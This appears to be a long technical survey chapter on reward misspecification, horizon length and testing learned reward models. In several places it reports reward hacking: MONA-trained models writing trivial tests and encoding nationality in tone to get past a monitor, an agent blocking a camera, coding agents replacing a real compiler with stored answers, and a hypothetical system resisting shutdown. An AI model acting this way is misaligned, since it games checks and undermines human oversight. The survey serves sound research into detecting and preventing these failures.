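At γ = 0.99, the second equation gives W ≈ 0.497V, and the first then gives V ≈ (h + 19.8)/0.512. Delivering is therefore worth about 37 under the true reward (h = −1) and about 41 under the proxy (h = +1). Holding the cup forever is worth h/(1 − γ), which is −100 under the true reward and 100 under the proxy.

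| γ | Proxy's value of delivering | Proxy's value of keeping the cup | What the robot does | True return | Best true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20.4 | 10 | Delivers | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 0.96 | 24.6 | 25 | Keeps the cup | −25 | 22.2 |
| 0.99 | 40.6 | 100 | Keeps the cup | −100 | 36.7 |
| 0.999 | 226 | 1,000 | Keeps the cup | −1,000 | 205 |

The proxy is equally wrong in every row. At γ = 0.9 the error does no harm, because a delivery brings a reward of 20 at the next step and the robot gives little weight to anything more than about ten steps away. At a γ just below 0.96, the robot switches from delivering the cup to keeping it. With a long horizon, its choice depends on the average reward per step. A full round of waiting, holding and delivering takes 102 steps on average and yields a proxy reward of 21, or about 0.2 per step, while keeping the cup yields 1 per step.

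The loss per step therefore jumps from zero to about 1.9 at the threshold, then falls slowly towards 1.2 as the horizon grows further. It always stays below the general limit of 2e, which is 4 here because the proxy is wrong by 2. The total loss keeps growing, but a single change of policy causes most of the loss per step. Designers who tested the robot with a short horizon would have found its behaviour perfect, and would have first seen a problem when they lengthened the horizon and the robot never handed over a cup.

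The flip also depends on how rare orders are. If ε is the probability of an order at each step, the robot keeps the cup over an unlimited horizon whenever the proxy reward for holding it exceeds 20ε/(1 + ε) per step. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.2. Marklund and colleagues use ε = 1/15 in their example, which raises the threshold to 1.25, so a proxy reward of 1 for holding the cup would be harmless at any horizon.

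The paper's main theorem covers proxies that mix the true reward with the value function. However small the value function's share, the proxy leads to the worst possible policy if the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the first state is small enough. With a final reward of 20 and ε = 0.01, a mixture of about 6% value function and 94% true reward is enough to produce this result.

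Such a small error matters because of the shape of the achievable set. Over an unlimited horizon, each policy divides its time among the three states, so the set is a triangle. Its corners are waiting all the time, holding a cup all the time, and the prompt-delivery policy, which spends about 98% of its time waiting and 1% in each of the other states. The triangle is nearly flat because no policy can spend much time delivering. The true reward vector is nearly perpendicular to the triangle's long upper edge, so a slight tilt moves the optimum from one end of that edge to the other.

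### Environments where the flip can happen

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to this error. First, it has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often. Second, it has other states with high value but reward well below average, which the agent can visit without limit.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one agent stayed on the top rung of a ladder. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, another Atari game, an agent trained on a learned reward moved left and right below the window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to make the arrest.

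An agent can also collect reward repeatedly by moving in a loop instead of staying in one state. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its goal. It learned to circle the goal at varying distances without arriving.

Their other two cases are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient resists the urge to rewash their hands or recheck a lock, first for perhaps a minute and then for longer and longer. A reward model fitted to therapists' choices might reward each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise for years. In the other case, people want an AI system to shut down, and its reward model rewards steps towards shutting down. The system could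 earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. The two properties are still useful warning signs because designers can check for them before training. For the coffee robot, they could ask how often a delivery is possible and whether the robot can repeat or prolong any step that leads to one.

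If it can, they could reward the step through a shaping term instead of a bonus. With Φ = 2 for holding a cup, zero elsewhere and γ = 0.99, the robot would gain 1.98 when it picked up a cup and lose 0.02 for each further step it held the cup. A learned reward needs a different correction. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a method that fits the reward and the value as separate functions. The value function can then capture people's preference for seeing a full cup, so the reward function doesn't need to include it.

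### Learning a reward with a shorter horizon

A shorter horizon can also help at an earlier stage, when a program infers the reward from demonstrations. Xu and colleagues show that a learner with few demonstrations can do better with a discount factor γ below the expert's true one, γ₀. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

2R/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(S × P/δ)/(2N)) + R × (γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)).

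R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of states, and N is the number of recorded state-action pairs. P is the number of policies that can be optimal with discount factor γ under reward functions that give each state a single best immediate action.

The square-root term comes from estimating the reward from limited data. It grows with γ, partly because P does. At γ = 0 the learner considers only immediate rewards, and P is 1. As γ approaches 1, P rises to at least (A − 1)^(S−1) × S under mild conditions, where A is the number of actions. For an office with 100 squares and five moves, that is about 4 × 10⁶¹ policies. A longer horizon has much the same effect as a larger reward class because both give the learner more ways to fit a few demonstrations.

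The remaining part is the loss from planning with the wrong horizon. It simplifies to R times the difference between the two horizons, 1/(1 − γ₀) − 1/(1 − γ), so it shrinks as γ approaches γ₀. The best γ balances the two losses.

The bound is too loose for choosing γ. If the true horizon is 100 steps and the learner's is 10, the bound allows a loss of 90R out of a possible 100R from the shorter planning horizon alone. The proof also limits the distance from the true reward only for the closest reward that fits the estimated policy, and a learner might pick a different one that fits equally well.

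The experiments are more convincing. Xu and colleagues used four kinds of simulated grid:

- a 10-by-10 grid with four goals
- a 15-by-15 grid with six goals
- an Objectworld whose reward is linear in the features of nearby objects
- an Objectworld whose reward is nonlinear in those features.

The expert's discount factor was always 0.99. For each of ten random environments per task, the researchers tried 20 smaller discount factors, used each to fit a reward to 80% of the demonstrations, and kept the discount factor whose policy best matched the other 20%. They did this with a linear-programming method and with maximum-entropy learning.

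The best discount factor γ was below 0.99 in all four tasks and with both methods, however many demonstrations the learner had. When demonstrations were limited, raising γ generally reduced the number of states with a wrong action at first, then increased it steeply. Choosing γ on the held-out demonstrations worked almost as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

The best γ was high with very few demonstrations, fell as more arrived, and then rose again. The bound alone doesn't predict the fall, because it implies that the best horizon never gets shorter as data increase. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learner with very few demonstrations needs a long horizon to work out what the expert would do in states the learner has never seen.

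These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong reward even with unlimited data, because Xu and colleagues evaluate the reward and the discount factor as a pair. Suppose the earlier biscuit example is reversed, so that the person's discount factor is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.9. The learner then values the coffee at 2.87 biscuits instead of 1.11. A robot that also plans with 0.9 still treats a biscuit now and a coffee ten steps away as equal, as the person does. If the designers later raise the robot's discount factor to 0.99, it will fetch the coffee even when two biscuits are available immediately. Designers who fit a reward with a short horizon should therefore plan with the same horizon or refit the reward.

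The experiments count every wrong action equally, so they don't show how much true reward the shorter horizon saved. They also use grids small enough for a program to solve exactly.

### Training language models over one step or two

The clearest experiment with language models compares two horizons with the same rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step programming problems. The model first wrote test cases and earned a reward if they were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. It then wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed those tests.

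In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforces the choice of tests. In ten training runs, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues instead let each reward reinforce only the step that earned it, which led to lower measured reward but better programs.

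In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's with doubt. Changing the stated nationality greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained one step at a time made the best decisions possible without knowing the nationality.

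Language models were too expensive to train on longer sequences, so the experiment varied the horizon in a gridworld. The agent's task is to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. The agent can also block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a short horizon did the intended task, while agents with a longer horizon blocked the camera.

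An agent that optimises only one step needs another source of foresight. Farquhar and colleagues provide it with an approval reward, in which an overseer judges how useful an action will be later. When they added noise to this reward in the gridworld, agents with very short horizons failed at the task. Even with a lot of noise, though, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without reward hacking.

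An approval reward is an estimate of value, which caused the coffee robot's problem. With a one-step horizon, the same estimate is useful. If a robot holding a cup moves to the next state with the highest value, it will deliver the cup, because having just delivered a cup is worth slightly more than holding one. The robot keeps the cup only when it adds up those values over many steps. Whether a reward model that has learned value is dangerous therefore depends on the horizon of the policy trained on it.

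One-step training can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as a program that stores the expected answers to its tests. It also rules out good strategies that an overseer would not recognise, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. It fails if the approval depends on real outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead.

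A milder way to shorten the horizon is to lower the discount factor, which has a drawback even if the reward is correct. *ProCredit* (2026) proves that when an agent takes an extra turn that changes nothing, its return falls by a fraction 1 − γ of the later rewards. At γ = 0.95, one extra turn reduces those rewards by 5% and ten reduce them by 40%. In its experiments, discounting led language model agents to take fewer turns, and they lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks. Designers who shorten the horizon to guard against reward errors may therefore get an agent that gives up too early.

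### Long tasks and long training runs

In research on language model agents, "long-horizon" usually means that a task takes many steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes this from how much text a model can attend to at once and from whether it retains information from earlier sessions. Task length also differs from training length, which is the number of times the training program has updated the policy. Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation in long training runs on tasks of a single reply, and a model can spend ten hours on a task that it has never trained on.

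Most of the recent evidence concerns long tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests combined the same features, so the visible tests were a proxy that omitted interactions. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores was wider on larger projects. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines.

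A proxy that checks features one at a time misses more interactions as the task grows, because a program with ten features has 45 pairs that might interact and one with 100 has 4,950. This effect has little to do with discounting. Task size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and most failures were honest mistakes. For example, an agent might write separate code for each database command, and that code would fail when a query combined the commands.

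No training took place in these experiments, but the agents searched for programs that passed the visible tests. When Zhao and colleagues separately measured the effect of longer searches, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates persisted, and in several settings it grew. One search for a C compiler produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then replaced it with a program that looked up stored answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

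*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied task length more directly by linking one to seven steps into a chain. Across 13 models, cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four and jumped at five. But the fifth step was also the first that the graders checked against data the agent couldn't see. Thaman attributes the jump to this change, so the result doesn't show that length alone causes cheating. Every model cheated more on harder versions of the same steps, which took a median of 23 tool calls to complete honestly instead of 12.

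Thaman's evidence about training comes from a separate comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They share a base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied much more on reinforcement learning. On the same tasks, V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The models also differ in other ways, and the comparison doesn't show how cheating changes over a training run.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) gave agents 20 software tasks with time limits of two to ten hours and found attempts to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of 1,300 runs. It included no short tasks for comparison, so it can't show whether such attempts are more common in longer tasks.

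A fall in performance on longer tasks doesn't prove that the reward is wrong either. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) trained a small model on simulated household tasks and rewarded it only for real success. The model completed 76.7% of tasks that needed at most four steps and 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. It did worse on the longer tasks partly because partly successful attempts received no reward, so it learned little from them.

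Long tasks may also produce a different kind of failure from the coffee robot's. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) ran models many times on the same questions and coding tasks, and divided their errors into a consistent part and a random part. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share became, even between shorter and longer attempts at the same task. By contrast, a robot that keeps every cup makes the same mistake each time. However, a rising random share doesn't mean consistent errors are getting rarer, and the study didn't train its language models on faulty rewards.

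To separate these effects, researchers would have to train the same model for the same number of updates on short and long versions of a task, with a known error in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues came closest, but their language model tasks had only two steps. In May 2026, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* still listed reward hacking in multi-turn training as future work.

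## Testing a learned reward before training on it

The reward model tests that take the least effort use recordings the designers already have. Those that take more effort produce new behaviour, where most of the failures described so far appeared. It makes sense to run the tests roughly in order of effort, because a reward model that fails an early one doesn't need the later ones.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

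Designers usually start by setting aside some comparisons, fitting the reward model to the rest and counting how many of the held-out ones it ranks correctly. A low score is a good reason to stop, because it means that there are too few data, the reward class is too simple, or people disagree too much for any single reward to predict their choices.

A reward model can score well before training and still produce a bad policy. Tien and colleagues trained robots with reward models that ranked over 92% of new comparisons correctly, and the robots still failed. The same problem occurs in language models. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that do about equally well on three standard benchmarks. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while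 the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which reward models of similar accuracy also produced very different policies.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how well a benchmark's ranking of reward models matches the ranking of the results they produce. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. For two other benchmarks of personal preferences, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The paper's own benchmark did better, reaching 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Correlations this low are still a weak basis for choosing a reward model.

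Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on the prompts used for policy training predicted the policy's improvement much better than its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Designers should therefore test reward models on comparisons that resemble their own task.

### A small average error and a large regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model's error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards over the situations in the data. They show that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret if every situation has some chance of appearing in the data. But for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to have that error and still produce a policy with high regret.

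Suppose the coffee robot chooses one way to spend each day, and the reward model is wrong about only one of them.

| Choice | Share of recorded days | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 59.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait at the charger | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block the lift | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The average error is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. Only about one random pair of days in 500 includes a blocked lift, so the error barely lowers held-out accuracy. But a policy trained on this reward blocks the lift every day and earns 0 instead of 0.8, the largest regret possible here.

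A stricter limit on the error would prevent this. For blocking the lift to score higher than delivering coffee, the model has to overrate it by at least 0.8, which adds 0.0008 to the average error. Underrating delivery would add far more, because delivery is common in the data. If the average error is below 0.0008, the robot can't prefer blocking the lift. But if the lift is blocked on only one recorded day in a million, the limit drops to 0.0000008. Fluri and colleagues show that the tolerable error generally depends on the rarest situation in the data, and realistic tasks have so many situations that some are bound to be extremely rare.

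Collecting different data doesn't always help. If the robot has a thousand separate ways to do equally serious harm, at least one of them must make up 0.1% of the data or less. With enough such options, no data distribution is safe. In a blog post about the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in countless styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data will contain almost no examples of some of them.

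Penalising drift from the starting policy doesn't remove the problem either. With a penalty of τ times the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies each option's starting probability by e^(r/τ), up to normalisation. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the starting policy chooses each option as often as it appears in the table. The robot then blocks the lift half the time only if the learned reward for doing so reaches about 1.44, which makes the average error 0.0014. If the lift is blocked on one day in a million, the learned reward has to reach 2.13, but the average error is only 0.000002. The overestimate needed grows only with the logarithm of the option's rarity, so the average error falls almost in proportion to the option's frequency. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for language models trained on comparisons with a KL penalty. It applies when every prompt has a bad reply that the starting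 model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

These worst-case theorems prove that a dangerous reward model can pass the test, but they don't show that ordinary training is likely to produce one. Fluri's post leaves open how many real failures the theorems explain.

### Comparing two rewards with EPIC

Designers who have a reward they trust can compare the learned reward with it directly. In a benchmark, the trusted reward is the true one. Elsewhere it might be a model fitted to much more human data than the designers can normally afford. Two rewards can assign very different values and still have the same best policies, since one may be a positive multiple of the other or they may differ by a potential-based shaping term. Subtracting one from the other is therefore not enough to compare them.

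Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed the EPIC distance to ignore both kinds of difference. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a set of transitions to compare, each consisting of a state s, an action a and a next state s′.
2. Adjust each reward with the formula

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

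   where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn independently at random.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the chosen transitions.
4. Convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The adjustment cancels any shaping term. Take the term from the previous section, with γ = 0.99 and Φ = 2 while the robot holds a cup. Picking up a cup earns 1.98, continuing to hold it earns −0.02, putting it down earns −2 and staying empty-handed earns 0. If both states are equally likely, the average reward is −1.01 for a move that starts with a cup, 0.99 for one that starts without and −0.01 overall. The adjusted reward for picking up a cup is then

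1.98 + 0.99 × (−1.01) − 0.99 − 0.99 × (−0.01) = 0,

and the other three moves also come to zero. The correlation takes care of differences in scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues proved that regret is at most a constant times the EPIC distance. The constant grows with the horizon and with K. K is the largest ratio of how often the best policies make a transition to how often that transition appears in the chosen set. For an office with 100 squares and five moves, K can reach 50,000 even if the set covers every transition equally. The bound implies that regret vanishes as the distance approaches zero, but it is too loose for a measured distance to give a useful limit on regret.

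The distance also depends on which transitions the designers choose. To show this, Gleave and colleagues wrote a reward called Mirage for a maze in which an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it gives more reward than at the goal. They used transitions from three sources to compare Mirage with a reward learned from comparisons.

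| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture of both | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2. When tested on transitions from random or expert behaviour alone, Mirage looks much better than the learned reward, although training on it ruins the policy. Random actions rarely get round the wall, and the expert heads straight for the goal. A mixture of the two often gets round the wall and then wanders, which exposes the flaw. Designers should choose transitions that cover as much plausible behaviour as possible, though they can't know whether they have included the ones that would expose a flaw. This dependence on the choice of transitions also explains why Tien and colleagues' larger network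 was closer to the true reward on one set of situations and further from it on another.

Designers who have no trusted reward to compare against can measure the distances between several learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards, learned with different methods or data, is more likely to be right. But the rewards can be similar because they share a mistake, such as a missing feature.

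When transitions are too numerous or too hard to model, it is simpler to compare how two rewards rank whole attempts. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this because training a policy for each candidate reward would take too much compute. It measures agreement over all the attempts, not just those with the highest scores. This gives a fuller picture of the reward, but a policy will exploit only the mistakes at the top of the ranking, not those at the bottom.

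### What DARD and STARC repair

EPIC combines states at random, so it evaluates the learned reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room. The reward was never fitted to such transitions, so its scores for them can be almost anything. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed DARD, which draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves.

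In one test, an agent had to steer between bouncing balls. One learned reward produced policies at least as good as those trained on the true reward, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, about the same as for an unrelated reward. Its DARD distance was 0.028. In Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, EPIC placed a reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted directly to reward values. This ranking was wrong, since policies trained on the two rewards achieved returns of 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ranked the rewards correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 barely reflected how much the policies differed.

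DARD relies on the environment staying much the same after the test, whereas EPIC allows for arbitrary changes. DARD also works poorly when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, because small errors in the learned reward then outweigh the real differences. This happens, for example, when a robot acts many times a second and its reward depends on its distance from a goal.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, deal with another harmless difference. When an action can lead to several next states, only the average reward over those states affects a policy's return. EPIC and DARD can still report a distance between rewards that differ only in how they divide up that average. STARC is a family of distances that removes this difference too. One version works like this:

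1. Choose any fixed policy, such as random actions, and estimate its value V(s) in each state under the reward R.
2. Replace R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states.
3. Divide the result by its overall size, so that scale no longer matters.
4. Measure the ordinary distance between the two adjusted rewards.

The distance d is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved that if switching from one policy to another raises the learned reward, the switch lowers the true reward by at most U × d, measured as a fraction of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. At least one such switch lowers it by L × d or more. U and L are constants for a given environment, so the worst-case loss is small if and only if d is small.

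EPIC has no lower limit of this kind, and its upper limit is relative to the size of the reward function instead of the range of returns, which matters when that range is narrow. If every available policy earns between 4.9 and 5, a policy that earns 0.1 less than the best is the worst one.

Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small simulated environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the version of STARC above. The distance is harder to measure in larger environments because it has to be estimated from samples. In Reacher, the estimate was 0.90 for a reward equivalent to the true one, which should have had a distance of 0. The estimates still put four test rewards in the expected order, so designers could use them to choose between candidates but not to set a pass mark. The guarantee also applies only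 to the exact distance, which counts every transition. An estimate based on recorded trips can miss the blocked lift, just as held-out accuracy does.

### Best-of-n sampling and unintended changes

Best-of-n sampling gives an early look at where training will push a policy. Designers can compare the highest-scoring replies, or the robot's highest-scoring trips, with typical samples and check whether the high-scoring ones are better, or just longer or more confident.

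Checking one suspicious feature at a time can mislead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for each token (a word or part of one). As the penalty rose from zero to its highest setting, the average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 on open-ended trivia questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One plausible reason is that shorter replies leave out expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to score confident replies highly.

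Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test replies, even one that uses the true reward, can reliably show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or went too far. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, and produces each of these outcomes by changing only the starting policy. Measuring the behaviour of the optimised policies before and after the correction distinguishes the outcomes, as long as the measurements include true reward and every irrelevant feature that might have changed.

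They also retested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Over all the replies in a chatbot test set, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling compares replies to the same prompt, and within prompts, four of the models now tended to give higher rewards to shorter replies. For three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original one. For one model, the accuracy of the selected answers on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 percentage points.

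As a practical test, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n sampling or a short training run with at least two different starting policies. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) along with correctness. None of the 30 bias-correction papers they surveyed reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved to another feature. Their list of features is a minimum, and a bias can still move to a feature that nobody measures.

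Best-of-n sampling can also miss flaws in a reward model, because it only selects from what the current policy already produces. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model performed similarly under best-of-n sampling, but two of them quickly led to reward hacking in PPO training.

### Training a trial policy

Designers can train a trial policy on the learned reward, in simulation if mistakes could hurt someone, and then compare it with behaviour they know to be good. The trial policy can reach behaviour that sampling would almost never produce. Tien and colleagues used this comparison to trace their robots' failures to the learned rewards, which scored the failed policies above successful ones. If a reward model had scored the successful policy higher, the trial would have been inconclusive, because training would have failed to find behaviour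 with a higher learned reward.

Outside an experiment, designers can use good demonstrations in place of the successful policy and have people watch the demonstrations and the trial policy to judge which is better. Designers should be most concerned when the reward model scores the trial policy higher but people don't judge it to be better.

A wrong reward can also pass a trial. Suppose the coffee robot's staff prefer the corridor to the outside route and the outside route to the kitchen, but the reward model has the last two in the wrong order. The trial policy takes the corridor, as the staff want, so the error doesn't show until the corridor closes and the robot goes through the kitchen instead of outside. Gleave and colleagues use a similar example to argue for comparing rewards directly.

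A trial should also start from the same policy as the planned training run. In one maze experiment, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trained policies and rewards together, and the policies earned between −5.1 and −5.4. New policies trained from scratch on the same rewards earned about −27 and −31. The rewards seemed reasonable for the transitions the original policies made, but not for those a new policy made while learning. The trial policy should also be as capable as is practical, since some of the failures that Pan and colleagues found appeared only in larger policy networks.

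When a trial fails, looking at the reward model's inputs can help explain why. A *saliency map* shows how much the score changes when each input increases slightly. An input matters most if it has a strong effect on the score and varies widely in the trial policy's behaviour. In Reacher, the speed of one joint had both properties, which explained why the arm spun. The map also showed that the model rewarded a larger vertical gap between the arm's tip and the target, which it should have penalised. In itch scratching, the model gave too much weight to the movement of two joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

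Designers can draw such a map before the trial, but they won't know how far the policy will push each input. The map also describes only small changes around particular states, and it can't include an input that the model never received. To find a missing feature, designers need other evidence, such as human corrections that the known features can't explain.

### Errors that do no harm

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, but some errors don't affect training and others speed it up. Shang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of *policy gradient* training, the standard way to train language models with reinforcement learning. If the outputs share no features, training pushes the score that determines an output's probability at a rate of

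π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. Common outputs get a stronger push than rare ones, even when the rare ones are better.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The push on an output is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.16 for the mediocre output and 0.0018 for the best one. The policy therefore soon produces the mediocre output almost every time. Its average reward is then close to 0.8, and the best output gets hardly any push. If the proxy mistakenly gives the mediocre output −1, only the best output gets an upward push, and the policy moves directly toward it. Simulations with the same three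 reward values confirmed this, and the error saved more time when the best output was rarer at the start.

Shang and colleagues divide errors into three kinds according to their effect on training:

- **Harmful:** a bad output gets a higher score than the best one, so the policy learns to produce it. A moderately high score for a common bad output can also do harm, because training may stall there.
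- **Harmless:** the wrong score is below the policy's average reward, so the output generally doesn't become more likely. An error on an output that the starting policy almost never produces is usually harmless too.
- **Helpful:** a common but mediocre output gets a low score, which keeps the policy from settling on it.

Errors on rare outputs can be harmless in Shang and colleagues' analysis but harmful in Fluri and colleagues' because the two assume different amounts of training. Shang and colleagues consider a limited amount. Their proof guarantees that an error is harmless if the output's probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Fluri and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy for the learned reward, however unlikely its behaviour was at the start. A mistake in the reward for blocking the lift may therefore have no effect in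 a short training run but ruin a long one.

Shang and colleagues' *harm-aware accuracy* doesn't count a wrongly ranked pair as an error if the worse output's score is below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using a separate reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to unlikely outputs didn't consistently help.

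The same reasoning applies to hand-written rewards. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the reply with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the model might learn only the easier one with the half-point reward but learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where only the half-point reward succeeded, so designers still have to try a reward on the policy they plan to train.

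The tests complement each other because each can miss errors that another detects:

| Test | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Too few data; a reward class too simple for the recorded behaviour | Errors in rare situations; features that predict choices only in the recordings |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Wrong rankings likely to affect the current policy | The same gaps in the data; errors that matter only later in training |
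| EPIC, DARD or STARC | Wrong weights and missing terms, given a trusted reward | Errors outside the chosen transitions; errors the trusted reward shares |
| Best-of-n sampling with feature tracking | Bias towards length, confidence or other measured features | Unmeasured features; behaviour the current policy almost never produces |
| Trial policy compared with good behaviour | Misread features; irrelevant inputs; value mistaken for reward | Errors that appear only in a changed environment, a longer run or a more capable policy |
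| Saliency map | Irrelevant inputs with large effects; effects with the wrong sign | Missing inputs; interactions between inputs |

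## Limiting and correcting policy drift during training

A reward model that passes every test before training can still make errors once the policy reaches behaviour that no test covered. Designers can watch for these errors while the policy trains, limit how far the policy drifts, and correct the reward when they find errors.

### Signs of drift in a training run

Suppose a team trains a chatbot on a fixed reward model and records the average proxy reward, the KL divergence from the starting policy, and an independent measure of quality, such as how often people prefer the new replies to the starting policy's. All three usually rise at first. If the policy overoptimises, the proxy reward and the divergence keep rising while the independent measure levels off and then falls.

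In runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and that the proxy reward eventually grew roughly with the square root of the divergence. The proxy reward therefore keeps rising nearly linearly with training steps even after the gold reward has peaked, so it can't be used to detect the peak.

The divergence is also hard to interpret by itself. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it, so a safe limit for one method is no guide to the other. Gao and colleagues also point out that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. Suppose training changes a chatbot's behaviour on only one prompt in a hundred, where it now always gives a harmful reply that the starting policy gave with a probability of 0.001.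 The average divergence rises by only 0.01 × ln 1000, or about 0.07.

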